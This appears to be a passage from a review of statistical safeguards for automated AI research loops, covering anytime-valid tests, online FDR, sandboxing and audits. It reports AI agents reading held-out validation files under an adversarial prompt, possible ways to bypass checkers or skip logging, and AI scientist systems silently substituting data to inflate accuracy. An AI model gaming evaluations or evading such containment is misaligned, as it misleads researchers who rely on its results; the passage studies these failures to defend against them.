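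A simpler rule that tests each hypothesis separately, without any FDR guarantee, also did reasonably well on these tasks, but it failed in artificial tests where real patterns were rare. Whether a loop needs an error budget therefore depends partly on its proposer, because one whose ideas are mostly right produces few false discoveries even without a budget. The proposer's quality can't be known in advance, and the five original approaches suggest that a language model's own judgment is a poor guide.

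## Tests that stay valid whenever they are stopped

Online FDR rules such as LORD set how small a p-value has to be, but they assume the p-value is valid. An agent that can add data at any time can easily invalidate it. For example, it might train a new method with ten random seeds, get p = 0.09, train with ten more and test again, and stop as soon as the result is significant. The hypothesis, the metric and the test stay the same, but the false positive rate is no longer 5%.

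### Repeated looks at growing data

Suppose the new method has no real advantage, and the agent runs an ordinary 5% test after 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 training runs. The chance that at least one of the five tests is significant is about 14%. It would be 23% if the tests were independent, but each one includes all the data from the tests before it.

Each additional test of the accumulating data raises the chance of a false positive. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated a comparison of two groups of pupils with no real difference between them. Testing after every ten pupils per group gave a false positive in 19.5% of studies by the time each group had 100 pupils, and in 37.6% by 1,000. The rate approaches 100% with unlimited data, as *Always Valid Inference* (2015) points out, so an agent that keeps testing long enough can make any useless method look significant.

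*Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) notes that a reader has to know how the experimenter decided when to stop, and may not be able to detect or correct a problem with that decision from the data alone.

One remedy is to plan the looks at the data in advance and use a stricter significance threshold at each. With five equally spaced looks, a threshold of about 0.016 at each keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%. Clinical trials often use such group-sequential designs. *The Anytime-Valid Logrank Test* (2020) explains that the basic version fixes the looks beforehand, and that a more flexible version still needs a maximum sample size. Neither lets the experimenter extend a trial because the results look promising but inconclusive. An anytime-valid test does, because its error limit holds for every stopping rule, including unplanned ones.

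### Evidence as a gambler's wealth

E-values make such tests possible and are easiest to understand as the wealth of a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is that a coin is fair, the gambler might stake part of the money on heads before each toss, at even odds and without borrowing. No betting strategy makes money on average if the coin is fair, but sensible bets tend to make the gambler rich if it favors heads. The wealth when the gambler stops is an e-value, and the sequence of wealth values over the tosses is an e-process.

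Ville's inequality limits how often a gambler gets rich by luck. In a fair game, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The proof is short:

1. Imagine a very large number of gamblers who play for up to n tosses, each of whom quits on reaching 20.
2. The game is fair, and quitting early doesn't change that, so their average final wealth is 1.
3. Let f be the share of gamblers who reached 20. They alone add at least 20f to the average, and nobody has less than 0. So 20f can't exceed 1, and f is at most 5%.

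The number of tosses drops out of the argument, so the limit holds for a game of any length. In general,

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

A test that rejects the null hypothesis when the gambler's wealth reaches 1/α therefore has a false positive rate of at most α, even if the experimenter checks after every observation. The bound also holds when the odds are against the gambler, because the average final wealth is then below 1.

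The freedom to stop at any time reduces a test's power. In the simulated pupil study, e-processes checked at the same 100 points gave false positives in only about 2% of studies, but they were slow to detect a real difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. One detected it in 21% of studies by 200 pupils per group and in 48% by 400. An ordinary test planned for 200 pupils per group would detect it in 52% of studies, and one planned for 400 in 81%. Here the anytime-valid test needed about twice as much data for the same power, although it could stop early when the evidence was strong.

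### PACE: a test for each proposed change

In June 2026, ZayxShawn (2026), in *PACE*, applied this kind of test to the decision that greedy acceptance makes in every cycle, whether to replace the incumbent with the candidate. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better. PACE works like this:

1. Start with a wealth of 1, and run the incumbent and the candidate on the same item.
2. If both are right or both are wrong, ignore the item.
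3. If only one is right, settle a bet of half the current wealth on the candidate. The wealth rises by half if the candidate was right and falls by half if the incumbent was.
4. Commit the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, which corresponds to a 5% level. If the items run out first, keep the incumbent.

The quickest possible acceptance takes eight straight wins, because seven bring the wealth to only 1.5⁷, or 17.1, and the eighth brings it to 25.6. Each loss halves the wealth, and making up for it takes almost two more wins. A candidate with one loss needs ten wins in total, and one with five losses needs sixteen.

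The candidate therefore has to lead by at least eight items when PACE accepts it, which is 20 percentage points on a set of 40 items. Detecting smaller improvements takes far more data. Suppose a candidate wins on 10% of items and loses on 5%, a real gain of 5 points. Its wealth grows by an average of about 4% per disagreement, so it typically takes about 76 disagreements, or about 500 items, to reach 20.

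The fixed bet is also too large for weak candidates. A candidate that wins only 60% of the disagreements is better than the incumbent, but a gambler who stakes half the wealth each time tends to go broke, because one win doesn't make up for one loss. If the gambler staked a fifth instead, the wealth would grow slowly and reach 20 after about 150 disagreements.

ZayxShawn tested PACE in loops where Qwen2.5 models solved grade-school mathematics problems from GSM8K and a separate language model edited their instructions. The loop reused 40 problems to judge the edits. Another 120 problems served as an audit and were never used for decisions. A committed edit counted as false if it did not raise accuracy on the audit problems, and as harmful if it lowered that accuracy.

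The controlled experiment started from an instruction with one deliberately harmful sentence, so the proposer could make one very large improvement by removing it. Each row averages five runs, and the last column gives the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | Rule | Commits per run | False | Harmful | Real gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | 33% | 57 ± 3 |
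| 1.5B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 57 ± 4 |
| 3B | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | 10% | 54 ± 30 |
| 3B | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 74 ± 4 |

PACE found the planted improvement every time and accepted nothing else. ZayxShawn acknowledges that the higher average with the 3-billion-parameter model could be due to chance, but the greedy loops were clearly less consistent.

An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of items had the same commits, error rates and average gains as PACE. The anytime-valid part was meant to reduce evaluations, and PACE did use about 18% fewer than greedy acceptance. But the published algorithm stops early only when it accepts a candidate, which happened once per run and saves at most 32 of the 40 items, so early stopping doesn't explain the whole reduction.

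ZayxShawn also tested a milder planted sentence, whose removal added about 18 points. PACE gained 14 points on average and greedy acceptance gained 18, even though 17% of the commits greedy acceptance made were harmful.

The stochastic experiment had no planted improvement. The models answered with some randomness, as deployed agents usually do, so the scores were noisier. Over three runs per model, greedy loops averaged 20.7 commits with the 0.5-billion-parameter model, 15.3 with the 1.5-billion one and 13.3 with the 3-billion one. The audit labeled between 72% and 100% of these false. Across its three runs per model, PACE made one commit in total with each of the two smaller models and none with the largest. Greedy loops showed a similar pattern on SVAMP, which also contains arithmetic problems, and on ARC-Challenge, which contains science questions. PACE accepted nothing on either dataset.

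It is less clear how much damage the false commits did. The smallest model lost 4.9 points of accuracy under greedy acceptance. The middle one lost 3.1, but with a standard deviation of 7 points over three runs, that could easily be noise. The largest made about 13 commits per run, all labeled false, and ended with the same accuracy it started with, so those edits can't have helped or hurt much overall. The audit is also coarse. If two versions disagree on a tenth of the 120 items, the standard error of their difference is about 2.9 points, so the audit will often mislabel a change that is really worth one or two points.

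### POPPER: several experiments on one hypothesis

E-values can also combine evidence from quite different experiments. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used this in POPPER, a system that takes a hypothesis in plain language and tries to refute the corresponding null hypothesis. One example is the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, a signalling protein of the immune system. Each round works like this:

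1. A language-model agent derives a measurable consequence, such as that ZAP70's activity should rise and fall with that of related genes across tissues. It sees the names of the available tables and columns and the earlier results, but not the data.
2. A second model rates how relevant the proposed experiment is to the hypothesis, and POPPER discards it if the rating is too low.
3. Another agent writes and runs the analysis, which has to produce a p-value.
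4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it by the evidence so far. It accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 1/α, and otherwise continues until it runs out of rounds.

The figures in the ZAP70 example match the conversion

e = 0.5 / √p

If the null hypothesis is true and p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, 0.5/√p averages exactly 1, so it is a valid e-value. A p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5. Two such results multiply to 25, enough to accept the hypothesis at the 5% level, although neither would be enough alone. Any p-value above 0.25 becomes an e-value below 1 and weakens the case. For ZAP70, the first experiment had a p-value of 1, which halved the combined e-value from 1 to 0.5. The second, at 0.0088, raised it to 2.67. The third gave no p-value, and the fourth, at 0.00047, brought the total to 30.8. The three p-values alone would give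 twice that total, so POPPER seems to have counted the failed third experiment as another 0.5.

The error guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- If the main null hypothesis is true, the null hypothesis of every experiment is true as well. Otherwise POPPER could correctly detect some unrelated effect and count it as support.
- Each e-value is valid given everything the agents have already seen, and the agents' training did not involve the data.
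- The decision to stop depends only on the evidence so far.

To measure false positives, Huang and colleagues shuffled the columns of the datasets so that no real relationship remained. They used DiscoveryBench, a set of 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, and two sets of gene hypotheses, one about interleukin-2 and one about interferon-gamma. The significance level was 10%, the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and each figure is an average of five runs. Fisher's method, in the third row, is a standard way to combine p-values. It assumes that the tests are independent and that their number is fixed in advance. The last row shows results for a general-purpose coding agent without POPPER's statistics.

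| Method | False positives, DiscoveryBench | False positives, interleukin-2 | False positives, interferon-gamma | Power, DiscoveryBench | Power, interleukin-2 | Power, interferon-gamma |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% | 64% | 58% | 59% |
| POPPER without relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% | 61% | 90% | 72% |
| POPPER with Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% | 74% | 80% | 65% |
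| Coding agent (ReAct) | 7.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 38% | 1% | 2% |

POPPER stayed at or near its 10% limit and still detected more than half of the real effects. The second row shows how much this result depends on the first assumption, which cannot be guaranteed by a theorem. The result also depends on the model: POPPER accepted 78% of the false interleukin-2 hypotheses with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a weaker model, compared with 3% with OpenAI's o1. The formula for combining evidence was the same, so the difference must come from the experiments and p-values that the agents fed into it.

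In one false positive, the agent set out to test whether genetic variants near the gene RAB39A affect immune traits linked to interleukin-2, but it measured only how those variants affect RAB39A's activity in one type of white blood cell. The resulting p-value was tiny but was not evidence about interleukin-2. Among 128 failed runs, which included missed effects as well as false positives, the most common fault was a misread p-value (36%), and in 17% an experiment did not follow from the hypothesis.

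The shuffled data can't test one part of the second assumption. The gene databases are public, so a language model's training data may have included descriptions of patterns in them, which the model could use to design experiments that are already known to succeed. Shuffling destroys those patterns, so having learned them gives the model no advantage on the shuffled data.

POPPER also limits errors for one hypothesis at a time, not the FDR across many. Huang and colleagues suggest controlling the FDR by passing POPPER's e-values to the eBH procedure, but they did not test this.

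### When PACE's guarantee fails

PACE has the same limitation. Its 5% guarantee applies to each candidate, not to the whole run, so a loop that tests a hundred useless candidates may commit up to five of them on average. ZayxShawn states this and tried to fix it by adding an online FDR correction, but the corrected version was too strict and never accepted the planted improvement at a 1% level.

Hu and Tang point out that even the guarantee for a single candidate fails in many real loops. The guarantee assumes that someone picks the candidate before seeing how it does on the test items. If a loop scores four useless candidates and then applies PACE to the best one on the same items, the chance of a false commit can be as high as 20%, because any of the four could have scored well by chance.

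Reusing the items can also make PACE's bets unfair, because they are fair only if a useless candidate is as likely to lose a disagreement as to win it. A proposer that has read earlier scores or failures from the same 40 items may write a candidate that suits those items, and that candidate can win more than half of the disagreements without being any better on new items. Lock-in has the opposite effect because a lucky incumbent is harder to beat, so the true error rate could be above or below 5%. Few false commits got through in ZayxShawn's loops, which also reused their 40 items, but Ville's inequality doesn't guarantee this result for loops that reuse items.

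### Stricter rules and final accuracy

Hu and Tang's preregistered study compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. All four first pick the best-looking candidate and differ in when they accept it:

- McNemar's test accepts the candidate if it wins significantly more disagreements than it loses, at the 5% level.
- Select-then-confirm picks the candidate on one half of the items and accepts it if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
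- The Bayes gate combines the candidate's score with data from a pilot run on how good such proposals usually are, and accepts it if the estimated real gain is positive.

McNemar's test uses the same paired comparisons as PACE, which this study did not include. The table shows the real gain in percentage points after 20 generations with 16 selection items, averaged over eight runs.

| Model and task | Greedy | McNemar | Select-then-confirm | Bayes gate |
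| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 6.3 | 15.8 | 12.4 |
| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 1.8 | 7.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | 0.0 | −2.3 | 0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −4.3 |

None of the rules reliably beat greedy acceptance. Across all four settings, select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower on average and the Bayes gate 2.1 points lower, though neither difference was significant. McNemar's test missed most of the available gain on TREC. With 16 items, it accepts nothing without a lead of at least five items (31 percentage points), and it made only three commits in 32 runs, compared with 69 for greedy acceptance.

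With 64 items, using McNemar's test led to 28 commits, 5 of which lowered held-out accuracy. Greedy acceptance led to 111 commits, 34 of which lowered it. The test worked as intended, but its final gains on TREC were still 4 to 6 points smaller because greedy acceptance also kept many real improvements that the test rejected.

The exploratory part of the study includes anytime-valid tests, with only three runs per setting. One version, which adjusts its bets to the results so far, accepted nothing in any setting with 16 items. On TREC with the smaller model, it therefore gained 0 points, while greedy acceptance gained 15.8. With 64 items, it gained 16.0 points, close to the 17.8 for greedy acceptance, but with the larger model it gained only 5.9, compared with 15.4.

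Hu and Tang also replayed single decisions on fresh items, using PACE as published. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, while the average PACE decision raised it by 0.02, mostly by keeping the incumbent. With 128 items, the average gain was 0.50 points for greedy decisions and 0.43 for PACE decisions. PACE is therefore safer when the data is very noisy, but this advantage disappears as the data improves.

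These results are compatible with ZayxShawn's, where the planted improvement was worth more than 50 points. On 40 items, that gain is easily enough for the eight-item lead. The gains in Hu and Tang's loops came in smaller steps. On TREC, the first commit brought only 38% to 54% of the final gain, and 16 items are far too few to confirm steps of that size. The same tradeoff appears in ZayxShawn's milder experiment, where greedy acceptance ended 4 points ahead of PACE.

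The two studies also emphasize different outcomes. ZayxShawn mainly counts false commits, and both studies found many of them under greedy acceptance. Hu and Tang mainly look at final accuracy, which can rise despite many bad commits if a few good ones bring large gains. The studies disagree most on whether greedy loops get worse when there is little to gain. Hu and Tang saw accuracy fall on Banking77 in their exploratory runs, but in the preregistered runs it fell by a negligible 0.6 points.

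The right rule therefore depends on what the loop is for. If users only want the best final program and will check it on held-out data, missed improvements usually do more harm than false commits. If the loop reports each accepted change as a finding, for example that a certain training trick works, it is unacceptable for a third of those changes to be harmful. A test like PACE is then worth using despite the improvements it misses, but it needs hundreds of fresh items per decision and a correction for the number of candidates.

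### Product experiments with a steady supply of data

Online services have far more fresh data than most research loops. In *ERCIM News* in 2026, Michael Scott Lindon of Netflix proposes anytime-valid tests for agents that run experiments on such services. His main example is the canary test, in which a company installs a software update on a small random group of devices, compares them with devices on the old version, and withdraws the update if it makes things worse. A bad update harms users until it is withdrawn, so engineers want to check the results continuously instead of at a few planned times.

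When a canary test fails, someone has to find out which change in the code caused the problem. Lindon suggests giving this work to an agent that reads the changes, guesses the cause, edits the code and launches a new canary test, again and again until the problem is gone. This is a research loop, and he assigns a separate statistical tool to each level of it:

- Within one experiment, an anytime-valid test lets the agent stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.
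- Across the hundreds of metrics in that experiment, such as loading time and video interruptions, eBH limits the share of false alarms.
- Across the agent's endless series of hypotheses, an online FDR method limits how many false discoveries it builds on.

Lindon reports no experiment with such an agent, but canary testing avoids some of the problems in Hu and Tang's loops. Each test collects new measurements, so the agent doesn't have to reuse a small set of items, and a popular service can produce enough data to detect small effects.

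When a canary test misses a real effect, a faulty update is released to everyone, whereas a miss in PACE only keeps an incumbent that already works. The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, so the absence of an alarm is not in itself evidence that the update is safe. Engineers also need to know how large a problem had to be for the test to detect it with the available data.

A check on held-out data by someone else would expose many of the errors that agents introduce by peeking at results or reporting only the best ones, so Lindon goes too far in calling formal statistical guarantees the only protection available. The guarantees also depend on the agent reporting every test and not changing the code that logs the measurements.

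## Building the statistical protocol into the software

A written instruction to log every test works only if the agent follows it. Most rules in Karpathy's autoresearch are written instructions, in a plain-language file that covers how to edit the script, when to keep a change and when to give up on a crash. The notes on the project, titled *karpathy/autoresearch*, mark only the five-minute limit on each run as also enforced in code.

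Even a rule in code may cover only part of what an agent can do. *ASCEND* (2026) describes agents that send jobs to computing clusters through a program that checks each request. The program can reject a forbidden request, but it doesn't control everything an approved job does. The agent can also bypass the program, because the agent uses the researcher's own account and nothing forces it to send requests through the checker.

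Sargsyan set out to build a loop that cannot break certain rules. He first posted the design in November 2025 and has since revised it. The design combines a ledger that no test can bypass, a harness that controls the data and runs the test, separate validation data for each hypothesis, and isolation that removes the validation files from the generated code's environment.

### The Research monad

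The orchestrator is the program that runs the loop. Sargsyan wrote it in Haskell, a language whose compiler checks how the parts of a program fit together before it can run. He calls the part of the orchestrator that keeps the error budget the Research monad.

A monad is a way to build a program out of steps so that some information passes automatically from each step to the next. In the Research monad, that information is a ledger of the remaining wealth, the times of past discoveries and the current test number. A test runs only when it receives the current ledger, and it returns a verdict together with an updated ledger for the next test. In an ordinary program, a test takes in data and returns only a verdict, so the programmer has to remember to update the ledger afterwards. With the monad, code that gets a verdict without this bookkeeping doesn't compile.

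The design also prevents a p-value from influencing the threshold it is tested against. The function that sets the next threshold receives only the ledger, which doesn't yet contain the new p-value. A person who sets thresholds by hand could see a p-value of 0.003 and then decide that 0.005 is strict enough.

But the monad counts only the tests that pass through it. The language model's experiment code runs outside Haskell, as a separate program. If that code could read the validation data, it could compare fifty versions on it and submit the best, and the ledger would record only one test.

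### The harness and its data

Sargsyan's software generates a harness from a short specification that fixes the data splits and the statistical test. The language model fills in only three functions, which supply the baseline, produce the improved model and evaluate a model. The harness controls what data the improvement code receives. It also runs the sign-flip test, so the language model can't switch to a more favorable one. If the generated code crashes, the orchestrator requests a new version, and it abandons the hypothesis after a fixed number of failed attempts.

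The baseline is a weak point because the language model writes that function too. Suppose the researcher's classifier gets 80% of 720 validation examples right. While reorganizing the code, the model leaves out a preprocessing step, and the baseline falls to 60%. A candidate that scores 75% now beats the baseline by 108 examples and passes easily, although it is worse than the researcher's original classifier. Sargsyan acknowledges that his system would not detect this error. To fix this, the harness could run the researcher's original code as the baseline and give the language model no access to it.

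The test also has to be able to produce p-values below the thresholds set by the error budget. In Sargsyan's experiment on the make_moons data, the two strongest improvements both had a p-value of 0.00005. A sign-flip test that compares 20,000 averages can't produce a smaller value, so this was probably the limit of his test. With the same initial wealth, the LORD threshold falls below 0.00005 if the first 20 tests make no discovery, and from then on no improvement could pass, however large. More random flips would solve this with little extra computation.

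Getting enough data is harder, because the software reserves a separate part of the validation data for each hypothesis before any testing. Suppose a candidate corrects the baseline on 4% of examples and makes new errors on 2%, a real gain of 2 percentage points. The candidate needs about 2,500 examples for an 80% chance of passing a significance threshold of 0.0005, so 100,000 examples would last for only 40 hypotheses. Sargsyan mentions Dwork and colleagues' reusable holdout as an alternative when data is scarce.

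### Removing the validation files

The last part of the design is a sandbox that uses a mount namespace, an operating system feature that gives a program its own view of the file system. That view doesn't include the validation files, so the program can't open them even with their exact path.

Sargsyan tested the sandbox with programs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote under two prompts. One prompt gave ordinary instructions, while the other rewarded the model only for validation accuracy and told it to load any validation or test data it could find. Both included the exact path of the validation file. For each prompt, the model wrote 50 programs for the public Wine dataset and 50 for a private synthetic one. Sargsyan ran each program twice, once with the files in place and once in the sandbox. A monitor recorded every time the program, or any process it started, opened the validation file.

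One of the 100 programs written under the adversarial prompt did not compile. The other 99 read the file when it was in place, but none could read it in the sandbox. None of the 100 programs written under ordinary instructions tried to read it.

The 100% rate is not evidence that the model tends to cheat, because the prompt told it to take the data. Under ordinary instructions, there were no attempts in 100 programs, which is reassuring but compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. At that rate, a loop with a hundred experiments would have a 95% chance of at least one attempt.

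The experiment also doesn't measure how well the sandbox would resist a persistent agent. The model wrote each program once, and the same program ran in both settings, so the model could not respond to a missing file. The 99 failures in the sandbox are more like one simple attack repeated 99 times than 99 different attacks. An agent in a loop would see the error message and could look for another copy of the data.

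Isolating the validation file can't keep a program from getting the examples if the dataset is public. Many software libraries include the Wine dataset, so a program can rebuild the validation examples without opening the file. None of the programs did this, but the prompt gave them the file's path, which was an easier route. To prevent it, a researcher would have to use private data or monitor which libraries the code calls.

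The most immediate gap is that the orchestrator does not yet use the sandbox. In the current loop, the harness does not pass the validation data to the improvement code, but that code could still open the files on disk.

*Scientist World* (2026) builds isolation into the research loop. Once the agent's method passes a check on the training data, the software makes its directory read-only and runs the held-out evaluator from a clean copy. If the test job fails, the agent gets five turns to fix problems such as missing packages without changing the method. If the job still fails, the agent gets three more turns in which it can edit the method, and the software flags these turns in the log. The test data and the evaluator stay locked throughout. The three extra turns carry a small risk, because an error message from the test job might reveal something about the hidden data.

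*GRACE-DS* (2026) withholds less. Its agents receive the validation examples, but the evaluator keeps their labels and the entire hidden test set private. At the end, the evaluator picks the candidate with the best validation score, reproduces it in a fresh environment, and tests it once on the hidden data. These measures stop an agent from copying labels or relying on leftover files, but the chosen candidate's validation score is still subject to the winner's curse.

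### What the proofs establish

Sargsyan also checked the mathematics behind his error budget with Lean, a proof assistant that verifies every step of a formal proof. In one of his Lean files, it takes 660 lines to prove that a true null hypothesis passes its threshold exactly as often as the threshold allows, even if the threshold depends on earlier results.

Lean verifies that LORD's thresholds stay within the bounded budget. It also verifies that LORD limits the marginal FDR, if a run with no discoveries counts as having one discovery.

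Two further Lean theorems limit the FDR itself, but neither fully covers LORD as the loop runs it. One assumes that the thresholds add up to at most 0.05. In Sargsyan's simulation with 2,000 tests, they would add up to about 0.8, because each discovery raises later thresholds. The other assumes that thresholds don't depend on earlier discoveries, but LORD's do. The full guarantee for LORD therefore still depends on the pen-and-paper proof by Javanmard and Montanari.

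The Lean proofs also assume that p-values under the null hypothesis are spread perfectly evenly between 0 and 1. The sign-flip test can't meet this assumption because it produces only certain values, such as 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its p-values are conservative, which the pen-and-paper theory allows, but Sargsyan has not yet extended the Lean proofs to cover them.

Lean works with exact numbers, while ordinary computer arithmetic rounds. Sargsyan constructed a two-test example in which rounding lets a threshold exceed the remaining wealth by about 0.00000000000000006. To rule this out, he rewrote the calculation in SPARK, a version of the Ada programming language whose tools can prove properties of code. The proof shows that no threshold can exceed the remaining wealth in the first 10,000 tests if the settings leave a certain margin, and his settings leave at least eight times that margin. His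 experiments used the Haskell code, but the two versions gave identical thresholds over 200,000 steps.

The table lists the four conditions for LORD's guarantee and the support for each.

| Condition | What is meant to ensure it | Support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Valid p-values | Sign-flip test in the harness | Assumed; backed by simulation |
| Thresholds based only on past results | Research monad | Haskell's compiler; SPARK's tools confirm it for a related calculation |
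| Independence from earlier decisions | Separate splits and file isolation | The design itself; leakage test of the sandbox |
| Bounded budget | LORD formula | Lean for exact numbers, SPARK for rounded ones |

The most rigorous proofs therefore cover the smallest risk. An overspend in the seventeenth decimal place has no practical effect. An invalid test like the cross-validated t-test does real damage, but all the proofs about the budget assume valid p-values. *Detecting Where Effects Occur by Testing Hypotheses in Order* (2026) has a similar limit. Its Lean proofs check the algebra deriving a bound on the family-wise error rate from two conditions, but it uses simulations to examine the conditions themselves.

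### Libraries that trust the caller

A loop can use the same thresholds without this machinery. *onlineFDR* (Robertson, Wildenhain and colleagues, 2019) presents a free R package that includes LORD, LORD++ and several other rules. The user passes in a list of p-values and gets back a threshold and a decision for each. When new results arrive, the user adds them to the list and passes it in again, and the earlier decisions stay the same.

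The package works well on large datasets. On 172,328 tests from a project that studies the effects of switching off mouse genes, LORD++ made 8,517 discoveries at a 5% target. The database's fixed threshold of 0.0001 gave 4,158 discoveries, and the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which needs all the results at once, gave 12,907.

But the package can't check where the p-values came from. Robertson and colleagues list the assumptions users must meet, including that every p-value is valid and final and that users submit all of them, not only the significant ones. Suppose a loop submits only p-values below 0.05, which the package can't detect. A true null hypothesis normally has a 0.2% chance of passing a threshold of 0.002, but one that has already passed the 0.05 filter has a 4% chance.

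In the mouse project, a central pipeline analyzes all the data, so its operators can make sure nothing is missing. In a research loop, a language model may write the code that calls the package, and Sargsyan points out that nothing stops this code from skipping the call or ignoring the verdict. His monad removes the option to leave a test out, but it adds no statistical power to LORD.

### Checks by language models

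Curie takes a different approach, and relies largely on language models to check each other's work. Kon, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Curie*, describe an "architect" agent that plans experiments and "technician" agents that carry them out. Between them sits a set of checks:

- A setup validator compares the code with the plan and looks for placeholders or invented values.
- An execution validator runs the experiment several times in a clean environment to see whether it works and gives consistent results.
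- A control module decides which step may come next, so a technician can't run an experiment before the setup validator has approved it.
- Write permissions let technicians add results to their own part of the plan but not change other parts.

Curie's control module and write permissions restrict what its agents can do, so Sargsyan is a little too harsh in writing that language-model agents carry out Curie's checks with no structural enforcement. The criticism applies better to judging whether an experiment is sound. Curie also has no error budget.

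Kon and colleagues tested Curie on 46 computer science questions, such as how the number of sampled answers affects a language model's success rate. All the systems used GPT-4o, an older model, and attempted each question five times.

| System | Code runs consistently | Code matches the plan | Correct conclusion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Curie | 78.1% | 73.4% | 36.1% |
| OpenHands (coding agent) | 32.4% | 40.2% | 10.5% |
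| Magentic-One (general agent) | 6.8% | 35.2% | 2.3% |

The checks seem to help a lot with making experiments run as planned, but almost two thirds of Curie's conclusions were still not correct. The benchmark doesn't separate false discoveries from missed effects or unfinished work, so it can't show whether Curie reports fewer false findings. Another language model graded most of the results, although people checked a sample of its grades and assessed whether the code matched the plan.

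### Fixed rules for what to report

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CONFIRM*, compared language-model judges with fixed rules more directly. Their system handles claims from brain imaging, for example that the hippocampus is smaller in people with Alzheimer's disease. It works like this:

1. A language model turns the question into an analysis plan with the outcome, the expected direction, the control variables, the datasets and the criteria for success.
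2. Before reading any outcome data, the software locks the plan and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the plan.
3. Ordinary code runs the analysis and applies up to five checks, which cover the number of tests, measured confounders, statistical power, agreement among alternative analyses, and replication in other data.
4. If a required check fails, the system withholds the claim. The language model can propose a revised analysis, but it can't change the question or the criteria, and each attempt adds to the number of tests.

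The software counts tests by taking the highest of three numbers: the tests declared in the plan, the tests in the agent's log and the variables the code fitted. If an agent declares one test but its log contains 40, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.00125.

The benchmark included 150 deliberately flawed claims. CONFIRM wrongly supported at most 3% of them, compared with 23% to 38% for the alternatives, which included language-model judges and simple significance rules. Some judges endorsed a difference between groups of patients who had mostly been scanned at different sites, even though the evidence they were given showed the problem.

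The 3% figure is less impressive than it looks, because Wei and colleagues built most of the flaws to violate the same requirements that CONFIRM checks. A claim with too few participants, for example, fails almost by definition. The benchmark does not show how CONFIRM handles flaws its designers did not anticipate, such as an unmeasured confounder. CONFIRM also recovered at most 61% of the claims that earlier research supports. Its stricter reporting standards only add requirements, so they can't recover more claims than the most lenient one.

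Software can also enforce decisions that people make. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a system for social science in which the lead researcher has to choose a question before seeing any estimates, and approve the method for identifying cause and effect before seeing the final estimates. Publication requires a third decision. The system makes preregistration's usually voluntary commitments the default, though a determined researcher could still get around them. Because each decision takes a person's attention, the approach is impractical for every experiment in a loop that runs a hundred a night.

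## Auditing what the loop did

Software can only enforce rules that someone thought of in advance. An audit can find other problems afterwards, but it needs more than the loop's final result. Suppose a paper reports that a new method beats the baseline with a p-value of 0.003, but omits how many comparisons the loop ran. If the loop ran only one, the result is strong evidence. If it tried 200 useless methods in independent tests and reported the best, the chance of a p-value that low is about 45%.

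To tell them apart, an auditor needs a record of the whole search:

| Entry in the record | What an auditor can check with it |
| --- | --- |
| Every candidate, including crashes | How many attempts a correction for multiple testing has to cover |
| Every score, and the data behind it | Whether the reported score is the best of many |
| Random seeds | Whether the result depends on a lucky seed |
| Data access | Whether an experiment opened held-out files, and how often the loop scored them |
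| Discarded results, with reasons | Whether the loop dropped runs because of how they turned out |
| Changes of protocol, with dates | Whether the metric, data split or budget changed after results came in |

A log with one row per attempt, like the one in Shin's forecasting loop, shows how many attempts the loop made and what each one scored, but not which files the code opened.

### Four tests of AI scientist systems

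*The More You Automate, the Less You See* tested two open-source systems that run experiments and write papers without human help, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a task so that the systems could not have memorized the answers. The systems had to develop a method that learns a hidden rule from labeled examples. Each example is a sequence of colored shapes, and its label shows whether the rule accepts or rejects it. A rule might accept only sequences with exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

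To test how the systems choose benchmarks, the researchers first asked each one to pick four of 20 datasets, which varied in difficulty and had random code names. They invented a record accuracy for each dataset, with higher records for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list about 80% of the time, although the order was random. The AI Scientist v2 spread its choices evenly when it saw no records. When it saw them, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%. A high record leaves little room for improvement, so this isn't clearly cherry-picking. But readers would learn little about harder cases from the resulting paper.

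To test for leakage, the researchers randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, which limits even a perfect classifier to about 80% or 70% accuracy unless it has seen the labels. They found no sign of leakage in 20 runs per system. However, five runs of The AI Scientist v2 scored above the limit, three of them at 100%, after the system had replaced the data with a smaller sample or data it had generated itself. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs. Agent Laboratory's papers didn't mention these substitutions, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes left them out too.

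The third test offered two equally reasonable accuracy measures. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to those with many colors. The researchers flipped labels so that one measure came out lower, but neither system consistently reported the higher one. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions. When the researchers listed the shape measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, and when they listed the color measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of 40 runs and used substitutes such as training loss.

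The most serious problem was post-hoc selection. Both systems have an internal scoring step that picks the most promising experiment. The researchers gave this step sets of five experiments, ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. They then reversed the order of the test scores and left the rest unchanged. A scoring step that ignored test results would make the same choices as before. Each column of the table covers 200 choices.

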